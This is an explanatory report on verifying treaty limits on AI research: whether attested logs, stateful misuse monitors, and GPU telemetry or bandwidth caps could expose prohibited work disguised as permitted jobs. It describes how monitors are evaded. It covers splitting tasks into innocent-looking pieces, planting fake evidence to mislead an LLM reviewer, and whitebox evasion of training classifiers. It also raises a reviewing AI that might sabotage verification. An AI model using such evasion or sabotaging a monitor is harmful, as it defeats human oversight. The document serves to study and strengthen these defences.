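# Disguising prohibited AI research as permitted work, and whether logs can reveal it

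## What would be prohibited, what would be allowed, and what the logs would record

Some proposals for an international AI agreement would have states limit AI research as well as the chips it runs on. Inspectors would check compliance partly by reading records of the work done in known data centers. A party could disguise a prohibited project as permitted work, and verification researchers disagree about whether the records would reveal it. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026, so the evidence comes from draft treaties, prototypes and related fields.

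### Why research as well as chips

AI systems improve through compute (the processing power used to build a model), data, and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns). Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that limiting compute alone would let progress continue through data and algorithms.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold every year. If that trend held, in a little over four years a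 run of 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the limit, would produce a model as capable as one trained at the limit today. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters of chips and eventually for home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should.

The trend is an average, and a single discovery can exceed it. By one estimate, the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is close to two years of ordinary progress. But the threefold rate comes from years in which companies could test ideas at any scale they could pay for. Scher points out that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a ban on large runs would probably slow algorithmic progress too, but not stop it.

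### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

The draft therefore restricts research directly. Its Article VIII covers work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, in four categories:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing resources that developing it takes;
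- decentralized training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods that aim to evade the treaty's compute limits;
- advances in the fabrication of AI chips or their components;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip research is on the list because it could make inspection harder. A more efficient chip draws less power for the same work, which makes a secret data center easier to hide, and a new way of making chips could put hardware outside the tracking system. Data-center records might reveal research on training methods, which runs as jobs in a data center, but chip research leaves its traces mostly in design software and factories.

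The draft divides restricted research, which covers everything in the four categories, into controlled and banned research. States may allow controlled research, but they must monitor it and open it to review by the treaty's Research Controls division. Nobody may carry out banned research ("prohibited" in the paper). The draft leaves the division to decide which topics are controlled and which are banned, and the division may propose changes to how the two are defined. Where delay would be dangerous, the head of the treaty's technical body can make a change immediately for thirty days. To keep the change after that, the United States and China, as the first members of the body's Executive Council, must both agree.

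A state also may not help with banned research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues explain why the rule is so broad with the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. That example concerns work divided across borders, but dividing work among jobs inside one data center poses a different problem, because one state is clearly responsible and may still see nothing wrong.

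Another version of the text, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. It has a fifth category, research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and its first category covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. A training change that made a chatbot slightly cheaper to run would be restricted research under *Article VIII*, but probably not under the paper's wording, which requires a significant gain in capability or a dramatic saving in development. The paper's wording would therefore allow a good deal of everyday engineering that *Article VIII* would restrict, but inspectors would have to judge how much a given result could advance the field.

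The drafters avoided having to judge an operator's intent in large training runs by defining any unauthorized run over the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article VIII has no equivalent definition.

### What stays allowed

Most current uses of AI would continue. Scher writes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving their existing models. The MIRI draft also encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robotics, so long as it does not advance general abilities. The conditions on training depend mostly on the size of the run.

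| Permitted work | Conditions in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Monitoring of the chips |
| Training runs up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors; only techniques on an approved list |
| Further training of an existing model, including fine-tuning | The same, with the ceiling at 10²³ FLOP |
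| Safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology | The technical body may grant exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so runs that need no approval can be large enough for real experiments. A run of 10²¹ FLOP needs no report under the training rules, but Article VIII may still forbid it if it tests a new training method. A legal run and an illegal one can therefore have the same size, hardware and duration.

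### What an attested log proves

The MIRI draft requires every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Article VII suggests that operators declare what their chips are doing and that inspectors rerun declared jobs to check the declarations. Cameras, resident inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic could supplement these checks. For organizations that might do restricted research, Scher also lists the option of keeping auditable records of code changes, meeting notes and computing workloads, perhaps with a cryptographically signed ledger of the code.

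Together, these make up an attested log, a tamper-evident record of every job at a declared site. A job is one unit of work, such as a training run, an evaluation, a batch of queries to a model, or one session of an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself). An entry might include the time, the chips, the number of operations, the person or team that ordered the job, digital fingerprints of the code, model and data, and the category the operator assigns to the work.

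The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, short strings that a computer calculates from a file and that change if the file does. By logging a hash, an operator can commit to a specific version of its code without handing it over, and open the file only if inspectors ask. Hashes also protect the log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry must rewrite all the later ones, and an inspector who has kept a copy of the latest hash will notice. Inspectors check that the log is complete by comparing it with the physical hardware. They know how many chips the site holds and when they were running, so they can demand a logged job for every hour of use. They can then re-run a sample of jobs to see whether the listed code produces the listed results.

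Little of this technology exists yet in a form that rival states would trust. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers who were still working on it in August. Scher lists chip-use verification among the mechanisms that need significant research before anyone could deploy them. The MIRI draft would require operators to switch off their chips wherever inspectors cannot get enough assurance.

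If the logging system works as intended, the log proves that the record is complete and unaltered, but not what the work was for. The operator supplies the category in each entry, and the log proves only that the operator stated it at that time. From the log alone, an inspector cannot tell a false category from a true one. The log is still useful, because a false entry becomes lasting evidence if a whistleblower later comes forward.

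### Splitting and relabeling

If a treaty banned research into training methods that get more out of the same computing power, a company could still test such a method and log the work as a fine-tuning run, a safety evaluation and a product test. All three entries could be complete and unaltered, and inspectors who reran the work could get the same results. But no entry would record that someone had compared the results to judge whether the method worked.

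The company has both split and relabeled its work. Splitting means dividing a prohibited project into jobs that each look permitted, which papers on the misuse of AI models call decomposition. Relabeling means declaring prohibited work under a permitted category. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. A company that files one large banned experiment as product development has relabeled it without splitting it, and an inspector might expose the false log entry by examining that single job. A company that splits a project carefully may log nothing false, since the fine-tuning run really was a fine-tuning run and the evaluation may have turned up real safety findings.

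An innocent company might do some fine-tuning, an evaluation and a product test in the same month as part of its ordinary business, and its log could look just like that of a company hiding prohibited research. Scher and colleagues also expect restricted results to turn up by accident. Their Article IX requires each state to set up secure channels for reporting inadvertent discoveries, and it suggests embedded auditors for projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A method for catching disguised research has to separate these cases at a tolerable error rate, even though permitted work vastly outnumbers prohibited work.

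This section covers only work at declared, logged sites. Scher regards secret data centers as the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions, and logs can't help with a site that inspectors don't know about. The MIRI draft also leaves sets of chips below the sixteen-H100 threshold unmonitored. To isolate the question of disguise, this section assumes that every relevant job runs where inspectors can log it, which favors the inspectors. Under that assumption, the likely violator is an established company or institute that is known to the authorities, is good at AI development, and has plenty of legitimate work in which to hide a banned project.

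### Where matters stand in December 2026

Governments have not agreed to anything that would require such logs. Most of the pressure has come from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for steering the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement does not call for a pause. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Danny Sawyer of Google also signed, though he called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

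In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in the development of advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, while President Trump publicly backed continued development. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. After a meeting on 3 December the White House announced two deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026): an external auditor for model safety by the end of the year, and minimum standards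 for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither measure limits what research a company may do.

The MIRI draft presupposes joint leadership by the United States and China, which have so far only reached the stage of talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that rely on AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

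The newest proposals come closer to restricting work by its purpose. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model (the first and most expensive stage of building it) by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company's smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, a small example of MIRI's argument for restricting research. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. To enforce that pause, an inspector would need to know whether a given session of the new model was ordinary product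 work or helped develop its successor.

There are four main views on whether inspectors could detect disguised research. The most hopeful is that inspectors, with the help of automated review, can identify the purpose of jobs that look innocent one at a time by reading their records together. Others would have treaties ignore purpose and limit only what instruments can measure, such as chips and computing operations. A third group would put the burden on operators to show what their work is for. Skeptics think the benefits of catching disguised work would not justify the burden on honest companies and researchers.

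## The view that the records reveal the purpose when read together

Researchers developing a better training method write notes, code, experiment settings and results, and keep them because they need them later. Scher expects this habit to leave a paper trail. When AI agents do the research, even more of it is recorded, because monitored chips produce the agents' plans and reasoning as text. The hopeful view is that software could read all of this, work out which jobs belong together, and recognize a banned project that no single job reveals.

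This would help with the company that logged its test of a banned training method as three ordinary jobs. No entry recorded the comparison of the results, but the company will act on that comparison, using the method again if it worked and dropping it if it failed. An inspector who could follow code and models from one job to the next would see that some versions were reused and others were not, and could infer that somebody was choosing between them.

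The MIRI draft does not mention software of this kind. Besides embedded auditors, *Article IX* suggests interviewing researchers and tracking where they are and who employs them, though its list is open-ended. The automated reading comes from Scher's paper, which catalogs 28 ways to verify research restrictions and ranks them by informally weighing their costs and benefits. Scher calls the paper early work, but concludes that automated methods would be the best way to monitor declared organizations.

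### What the software would read

Scher's top choice for declared organizations is AI-assisted code review. An AI system would screen all the production and research code at an organization that might do restricted research, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents. Human inspectors would receive only findings relevant to compliance, such as that some code implements a novel training algorithm and is therefore restricted research. Programmers already use AI tools to review code, though mostly to find bugs and security holes. Scher concedes that outside inspectors would have trouble confirming that the review happens every time it should. The reviewing AI might also perform poorly, be tricked, or sabotage the verification.

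OpenAI already does something similar with its own coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model reviews the agents' sessions after they end, including their internal reasoning and the tools they used, and sends suspicious cases to people. The model looks for agents that depart from what the user wanted or break security rules, so it would have to be adapted to look for prohibited research. An operator with a banned project, unlike OpenAI, would also want the monitor to fail.

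For chips that run existing models, Scher proposes classifiers, small models that sort text into categories. They would read users' prompts, agents' tool use and the models' answers, and flag signs of restricted research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two rival countries might use one. The first country builds the classifier and the second has to run it. The second country can confirm that the classifier sends back only a verdict of "permitted" or "not permitted", so little sensitive information gets out. It cannot see how the classifier works or what verdicts it gives, which makes the classifier harder to game. A multinational committee with no outside network connection could then examine the flagged text.

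Scher and Thiergart think such a classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious project needs many queries and inspectors need to find only one. If the classifier caught one prohibited query in a hundred, and each detection were independent, a project that made 500 of them would have a 99% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, a disguise that gets past a classifier once will probably get past it again, so the true figure would be lower.

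Scher concedes that users or models could disguise their work. The classifiers would also have to cover nearly all the relevant chips, since running a model takes few of them. Adding AI research to the list of prohibited uses would be easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that every query goes through the classifier would be hard. Scher and Thiergart add that a rule against a whole subject, such as cybersecurity, may be easier to enforce than a rule against one use of it, such as offensive hacking. Restrictions on AI research are more like a rule against one use, because they leave a lot of AI work legal.

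Scher also wants inspectors to review training runs for novel methods. Operators would submit the code for every run on monitored clusters, or only for runs above a certain size. Software would then check that each method in the code was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, and report the result without exposing the code. The check could work even if inspectors missed the research itself. A company might split its experiments into hundreds of ordinary-looking jobs, but to build a better model it has to use the new method in a large run, where inspectors can find it. However, the software has to recognize a method that nobody outside the company has seen. Scher concedes that the check would not cover training in secret data centers.

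Scher puts auditable records that organizations disclose on request much lower on his list, tenth of twelve mechanisms for declared organizations. Inspectors could compare these records with information they can check themselves, such as product releases. Companies would accept this more readily than on-site auditors, but Scher concedes that it provides weaker evidence. He also proposes that organizations register their research plans in advance, which would put more of the burden on the operator.

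### Monitors that remember

Scher does not specify how the software would combine findings from different jobs. Researchers who study the misuse of chatbots and coding agents have worked on this problem, because attackers also break harmful tasks into innocent-looking requests. A single-job monitor scores each request on its own, while a stateful monitor also uses evidence from earlier requests. *TwinGate* (2026), a paper about split attacks on chatbots, defines a stateful monitor as a function F(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁) whose value is 0 or 1, where qₜ is the current request and Hₜ₋₁ is the history of all earlier requests. For an attested log, qₜ would be the current job and Hₜ₋₁ would be all earlier jobs at the site.

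Rereading the whole history for every new request would take a lot of computation, so designers have to choose what a monitor keeps. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tries two simple options. One monitor keeps a user's most recent requests, and works well when most of an attacker's requests are harmful. The other keeps the requests that looked most harmful so far, which helps when an attacker hides a few harmful requests among many harmless ones.

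A monitor that keeps only suspicious requests will discard pieces that look harmless. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that nobody can tell in advance which of those pieces will matter. A login page is ordinary web design until the same user also obtains code for sending email and a fake password-reset message. Their detector therefore keeps an inventory for each user. After each session, an AI model checks the output against an expert-written list of the components that various attacks need, and ticks off any it finds. The ticks never expire, and unrelated sessions add none. The system flags a user who has collected a large enough share of the components of any listed attack.

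The detector ignores the reason a user gives for a request, since anyone can make one up. This would suit a log in which the operator chooses the labels. But Isak and Dressman concede that their detector finds only combinations that an expert has listed. That is a bigger limitation for research than for phishing, because a banned project may be looking for a method no expert has thought of.

Monitoring with summaries depends less on a list of harms specified in advance. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic used to monitor customers whose AI agents operate a computer. A model condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. Sumers and colleagues give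 the example of a click on a website, which could be a test of the site or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. A monitor can't tell which from one click, but it may be able to from a long series. The system also flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned.

Inspectors could use the same method to read a month of a team's work in one pass. But agents would often do that work, and they seem difficult to monitor. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that agents that operate computers were substantially harder to monitor than chatbots, even with hierarchical summaries and access to the agents' reasoning.

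### Which jobs belong together

A stateful monitor needs a way to decide which jobs to consider together. Isak and Dressman group sessions by user account, which fails if an attacker opens several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups sessions by similarity. Its monitor gives each session a suspicion score between 0 and 1, converts the text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the session with those it most resembles. If the sum of a group's highest scores is high enough, or if a new request is fairly suspicious by itself, a language model reads the group's most suspicious sessions together and decides whether they form one attack. In tests, this caught more split attacks than a single-job monitor did, though it still missed some.

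The language model runs so rarely that about 99% of traffic has almost no delay. Inspectors don't have to respond within seconds, so they could use it to read far more.

An attested log would also give them better links than resemblance:

- **Shared code.** If two entries have the same code fingerprint, the jobs ran the same program. To find edited versions of it, inspectors would need the history of code changes, or software that compares the files.
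- **Shared data.** A dataset that turns up in the work of two teams connects them, especially if no product uses it.
- **Shared staff.** The log can name the person who ordered each job. This is a weak link, because one person may work on several projects, and one project may involve several teams.
- **Outputs that feed later jobs.** If one job produces a model and another job takes in a model with the same fingerprint, the second job depends on the first. Inspectors can follow these connections through a long chain of jobs.

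Linking too many records is as bad as linking too few. Isak and Dressman's inventory works for a single user because few people need both a copy of a company's login page and a fake password-reset email. A large AI company might innocently collect every item on a list of suspicious research components within weeks, and the monitor would then flag it permanently. Inspectors would have to group jobs by project, which is hard when the operator decides what counts as a project. A common purpose is also not suspicious in itself. *TwinGate* requires a monitor to let through harmless requests that share an aim, and most of the connected jobs at a declared site would be harmless too.

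### How weak signals add up

If one team in every ten thousand at declared sites is running a banned project, an inspector who has not yet seen a team's records should put the odds that it is running one at about 1 to 10,000. Each job in the records then multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the job if the team has a banned project, divided by the probability of seeing it if the team does only permitted work. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio of 1.3 raises them to only about 1.3 to 10,000, which is far too low to justify an accusation.

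If the jobs are independent, so that among teams of the same kind one job does not make another more or less likely, the inspector can multiply their ratios. Small differences in the ratio then matter a great deal:

| Likelihood ratio of each job | Product for 40 jobs | Odds of a banned project, starting from 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | about 7 | about 1 to 1,400 |
| 1.1 | about 45 | about 1 to 220 |
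| 1.2 | about 1,500 | about 1 to 7 |
| 1.3 | about 36,000 | about 3.6 to 1 |

An inspector might start by putting the chance of a banned project at 1 in 10,000. If each job is independent evidence and 1.3 times as likely under a banned project as under permitted work, one job means almost nothing, but after forty the inspector would be about 78% sure. If each job is only 1.05 times as likely, the inspector would need about 190 jobs to reach even odds.

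Multiplying the ratios only works if the inspector also counts the jobs that suggest permitted work. Suppose the suspicious trait is a certain change to the training code, which appears in 13% of the jobs in a banned project and 10% of the jobs in permitted work. A job with the trait has a ratio of 1.3, and a job without it has a ratio of 0.87 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.97. If a team with a banned project ran forty jobs, about five would have the trait and thirty-five would not, and the ratios would multiply to only about 1.1. The product of 36,000 requires all forty jobs to have the trait. An inspector who counted only the jobs with the trait would end up accusing honest teams.

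Jobs that depend on each other also provide less evidence than the same number of independent jobs. If a team always runs jobs in batches of five, forty jobs amount to eight pieces of evidence. If each batch has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the combined ratio is about 8.

Brown and colleagues add up the highest scores in each group without treating them as probabilities. They use separate test data to decide how high the total must be before they use the language model. To set a threshold like that for research, inspectors would need records from teams they know to be honest, and they would probably have to stage some banned projects for comparison.

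### Two ordinary jobs that are suspicious together

Sometimes the relation between two jobs is better evidence than either job alone. Suppose job A is a small fine-tuning run with altered training code, and job B tests the general abilities of the resulting model, or of some other model in weeks without A. If every team, honest or not, runs A in 10% of weeks and B in 10% of weeks, each job alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.10 = 1.

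But suppose that honest teams run A and B for unrelated reasons, so both happen in the same week only 1% of the time. A team with a banned project alters the training code in order to see what difference it makes, so it runs both in 8% of weeks. The likelihood ratio for the pair is

LR(A and B) = P(A and B | banned project) ÷ P(A and B | permitted work) = 0.08 ÷ 0.01 = 8.

A single-job monitor would multiply 1 by 1 and find nothing. The other kinds of week follow from the same numbers:

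| Jobs in the week | Banned project | Permitted work | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| A only | 2% | 9% | 0.22 |
| B only | 2% | 9% | 0.22 |
| Neither | 88% | 81% | 1.09 |

Five weeks with both jobs would multiply to about 33,000, nearly as much as forty jobs at 1.3. Weeks with only one of the jobs would lower the total. Counting every kind of week, the odds for a banned project with these numbers would take about a year, on average, to rise from 1:10,000 to even.

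The numbers are invented, and the 1% matters most. Testing a model after changing its training code is good engineering. If honest teams did it as often as teams disguising prohibited research, they would also run both jobs in 8% of weeks, and the ratio for the pair would fall to 1. Inspectors would then have to find a relation that is rare in honest work, such as a series of tests that compare variants of one training method on models that no product uses. How rare that is at a real company depends on ordinary engineering habits, which inspectors could learn only by studying a lot of permitted work.

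### What has to be true for this to work

The argument depends on a complete log, correct links between jobs, and some signal either in the jobs or in the relations between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part, and here a failure in one part can undermine the others. If job B were missing from the log in the example, the inspector would see only job A, whose ratio of 0.22 is evidence of innocence. A gap in the log could therefore help to clear a team with a banned project.

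Researchers have begun to work on completeness. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a proposal by Naci Cankaya and colleagues to put a device on every cable that carries data into or out of a facility. Each device would store a fingerprint of everything that passes through. Auditors could later ask the owner to send the same inputs again and check that the fingerprints match. In another paper, Cankaya shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly if they know how the operator set up its hardware and software. Previously, they would have had to accept approximate matches, which leave room to hide information.

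Even a complete log would hold mostly fingerprints of files, so operators would have to give the software access to the files themselves, presumably inside their own facilities. Some research would still be missed because it never runs as a job, such as when two colleagues compare results in conversation or on a laptop. Scher suggests monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and secure workplaces where they can't bring personal ones. Those measures would cover much of this research, but they are much more intrusive than reading a data center's records.

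### Fooling the reviewer

An operator that knows an AI model will review its files can write them to manipulate the model. Scher and Thiergart expect that models will need to resist jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules) better before they can do this review. They also warn that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.

To test this, Brown and colleagues had six people spend two months attacking successive versions of their monitor, with full access to its scores and groupings. Some planted false evidence, such as fake approvals, to mislead the language model that reads sessions together. The monitor still caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they did this. The attackers also found ways to make related tasks look different, so that the monitor put them in separate groups. In response, Brown and colleagues had it compare each new request with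 several related groups.

A miss rate of 18% would not be reassuring if a government could practice until it found something that worked. The attackers could see how the monitor scored them, but under Scher and Thiergart's design the inspected country would not see the verdicts, which would make practice much less useful.

Logs also let inspectors check the same work again later. Someone who misuses a chatbot has to get past the monitor only once, and may have what they want before anyone looks again. An operator at a declared site would have to keep its files, and if it altered them, they would no longer match their fingerprints. Inspectors could review the same files with a better model five years later, or have each country use its own. A disguise would have to fool all of these models, including ones that did not exist when the operator wrote the files. Late discovery would do little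 good if the project had already succeeded, but the prospect of it might deter a company whose staff could face prison.

People can check the software's work. In Anthropic's system, each report cites the interactions behind it. When a report looked bad, staff read those interactions and a random sample of the user's others. Treaty inspectors could also draw random samples from teams that the software had cleared, to look for what it missed. But if the files would convince a human expert too, neither sampling nor a better reviewer would help.

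## The view that only measurable things should be limited

If a banned project's files would fool both human experts and machines, reading them will not expose it. Supporters of the second view therefore want treaties to limit quantities that instruments can measure, such as the number of chips a state owns, the number of operations in a training run, or the amount of data that passes between groups of chips.

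Under such a treaty, the company that tested a new training method through three ordinary jobs would have broken no rule, provided each run stayed below the limit. Inspectors would not need to know why it ran them. Relabeling would gain the company little, because a power meter gives the same reading however the job is labeled. An operator could still split an oversized run into pieces that each fall below the limit, but inspectors could add up the pieces, which is easier than judging intentions.

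Limiting only measurable things would also burden honest companies less. Inspectors can measure power and network traffic without seeing a company's models, data or code, and the company can work out in advance whether a run would exceed the limit. But the treaty would have to allow any research that fits under the limit, including much of what Article VIII would ban.

### From counting operations to six layers

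*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed monitoring computation to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. In October 2023, a US executive order began requiring developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government rescinded it in January 2025. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies, which rent out chips, do much of the monitoring. These companies already record which hardware a customer orders and for how long, as well as energy use and network traffic, because they need this information to run their business.

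*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adapts the idea to rival states and describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff who agree to interviews, and national intelligence agencies. The hardware layers compare the declared jobs with the chips' total capacity, much as inspectors would check that an attested log is complete.

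The RAND researchers and co-authors who developed this scheme interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible way to counter every form of cheating they considered. They still expect that states could get around the hardware layers until engineers solve several open problems. They also limit the scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to keep inspectors out of small clusters and home computers. The power used by smaller violations could fall within a meter's margin of error.

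### Telling training from inference

Many of these proposals need workload classification, which means inferring from physical measurements what kind of computation a chip is doing. The most useful distinction is between training a model and inference, which is running a finished one. Inference uses a forward pass, in which the chip passes text through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much as inference on it. An operator can spread out the backward passes or do fewer of them, but can't train a model without any.

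Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether inspectors could recognize training from nine counters that Nvidia's chips already keep. The counters record how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip, and it reveals nothing about the content of the work. The classifier then goes through four steps:

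1. It cuts the readings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds.
2. For each window it calculates 166 statistics, such as the average power draw, how much memory use varies, and whether power rises and falls in a regular rhythm.
3. A random forest (here 400 decision trees that vote) compares these statistics with examples whose type is known, and estimates the probability that the window shows training.
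4. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the classifier reports training. An inspector looking for secret runs would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would probably set it higher to avoid bothering customers.

The rhythm of a chip's activity matters because its overall level can be misleading. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 setups that did no training, and 101 of them had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

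The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop's graphics card to data-center hardware. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of them disguised as something else. The rest were inference and unrelated work such as scientific computing and video processing. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall, and its false-positive rate was 3.06%.

To see how the classifier would cope with an opponent, they played both sides for five rounds, each time designing new ways to disguise training and then retraining the classifier to catch them. The important test used a type of disguise left out of the classifier's training data. It caught an average of 95.2% of these when the evader had no inside knowledge of the classifier, and at least 99.6% when the training ran on several chips at once. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's workings, and detection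 of unfamiliar disguises ranged from 87% down to 43%. The lowest figure was for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model.

The classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, so a flag on a job declared as inference multiplies the odds that it is really training by about 32 (the likelihood ratio). If one such job in 10,000 is falsely declared, a flag raises the odds from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 310. Inspectors would then have to clear about 300 correctly declared jobs for each falsely declared one, which they could do only with a second check that took little effort. The classifier would miss more than half of the cases that used the hardest disguise, so the absence of a flag would be weak evidence against that disguise.

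The experiments also differed from conditions at a real site. Rahman and Tajdari used single machines with at most eight chips, all made by Nvidia, and assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings. At a real site, an operator that controls a machine's software could report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want hardware that protects the counters, signs the readings on their way to the inspectors, and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. This makes much of the problem one of hardware security, which engineers have yet to solve.

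### Who gets to see the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call an evader who knows how the classifier works "a disaster scenario for governance", and compare it to a developer that infiltrates the regulator and steals the classifier. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody would need to steal anything, because two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the classifier before accepting it, and so would know how it works from the first day.

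For a treaty, the objection seems right, and the figures of 43% to 87% are the better basis for planning. The 95.2% average applies better to a cloud company that watches its own customers and can keep its methods private. The reply suggests publishing the detector but keeping secret when inspectors will take measurements and which measurements they will check. That would make disguising research riskier, though Rahman and Tajdari did not test it.

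Supporters of this view also argue that disguising a frontier training run would waste so much computation that nobody could afford it. Critics reply that an operator with motives other than money can pay the extra cost and wait. Overhead that would ruin a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars might be a minor expense for a small experiment.

### Capping the traffic between chips

A limit on network traffic would make large training runs impractical without anyone having to recognize them. Companies train large models on many machines at once, each working on different text, and at every step the machines exchange their proposed changes to the model. Copies of a finished model that answer separate queries don't need to communicate with each other. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggested dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very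 slow ones between groups.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much more bandwidth training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. In training, a machine would have to exchange on the order of 100 gigabytes a second with the others. For inference, a rack of 72 chips needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second, even when generating text at a generous rate. The difference is roughly 100,000-fold, so a bandwidth limit could be far too low for training and still leave plenty of room for inference.

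They built a prototype in a project that Scher supervised for MIRI, using two machines with two chips each. Training sent about a gigabyte a second between the machines, and inference sent about 10 kilobytes, again a factor of 100,000. They propose a limit of one megabyte a second. Text and video generation stayed well below it, but image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, so a busier service might need a higher limit. Loading a model onto the chips also briefly exceeds the limit, and inspectors would have to allow for that.

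Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a published training method that communicates much less often. It cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts were still clearly distinguishable from inference. They don't claim their results are conclusive. Their monitor is software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify its reports, and they tested only four chips, far fewer than a data center has. They expect the limit to work best against pre-training and are unsure about light fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, consists largely of inference. The limit also doesn't affect training that fits inside one group of chips.

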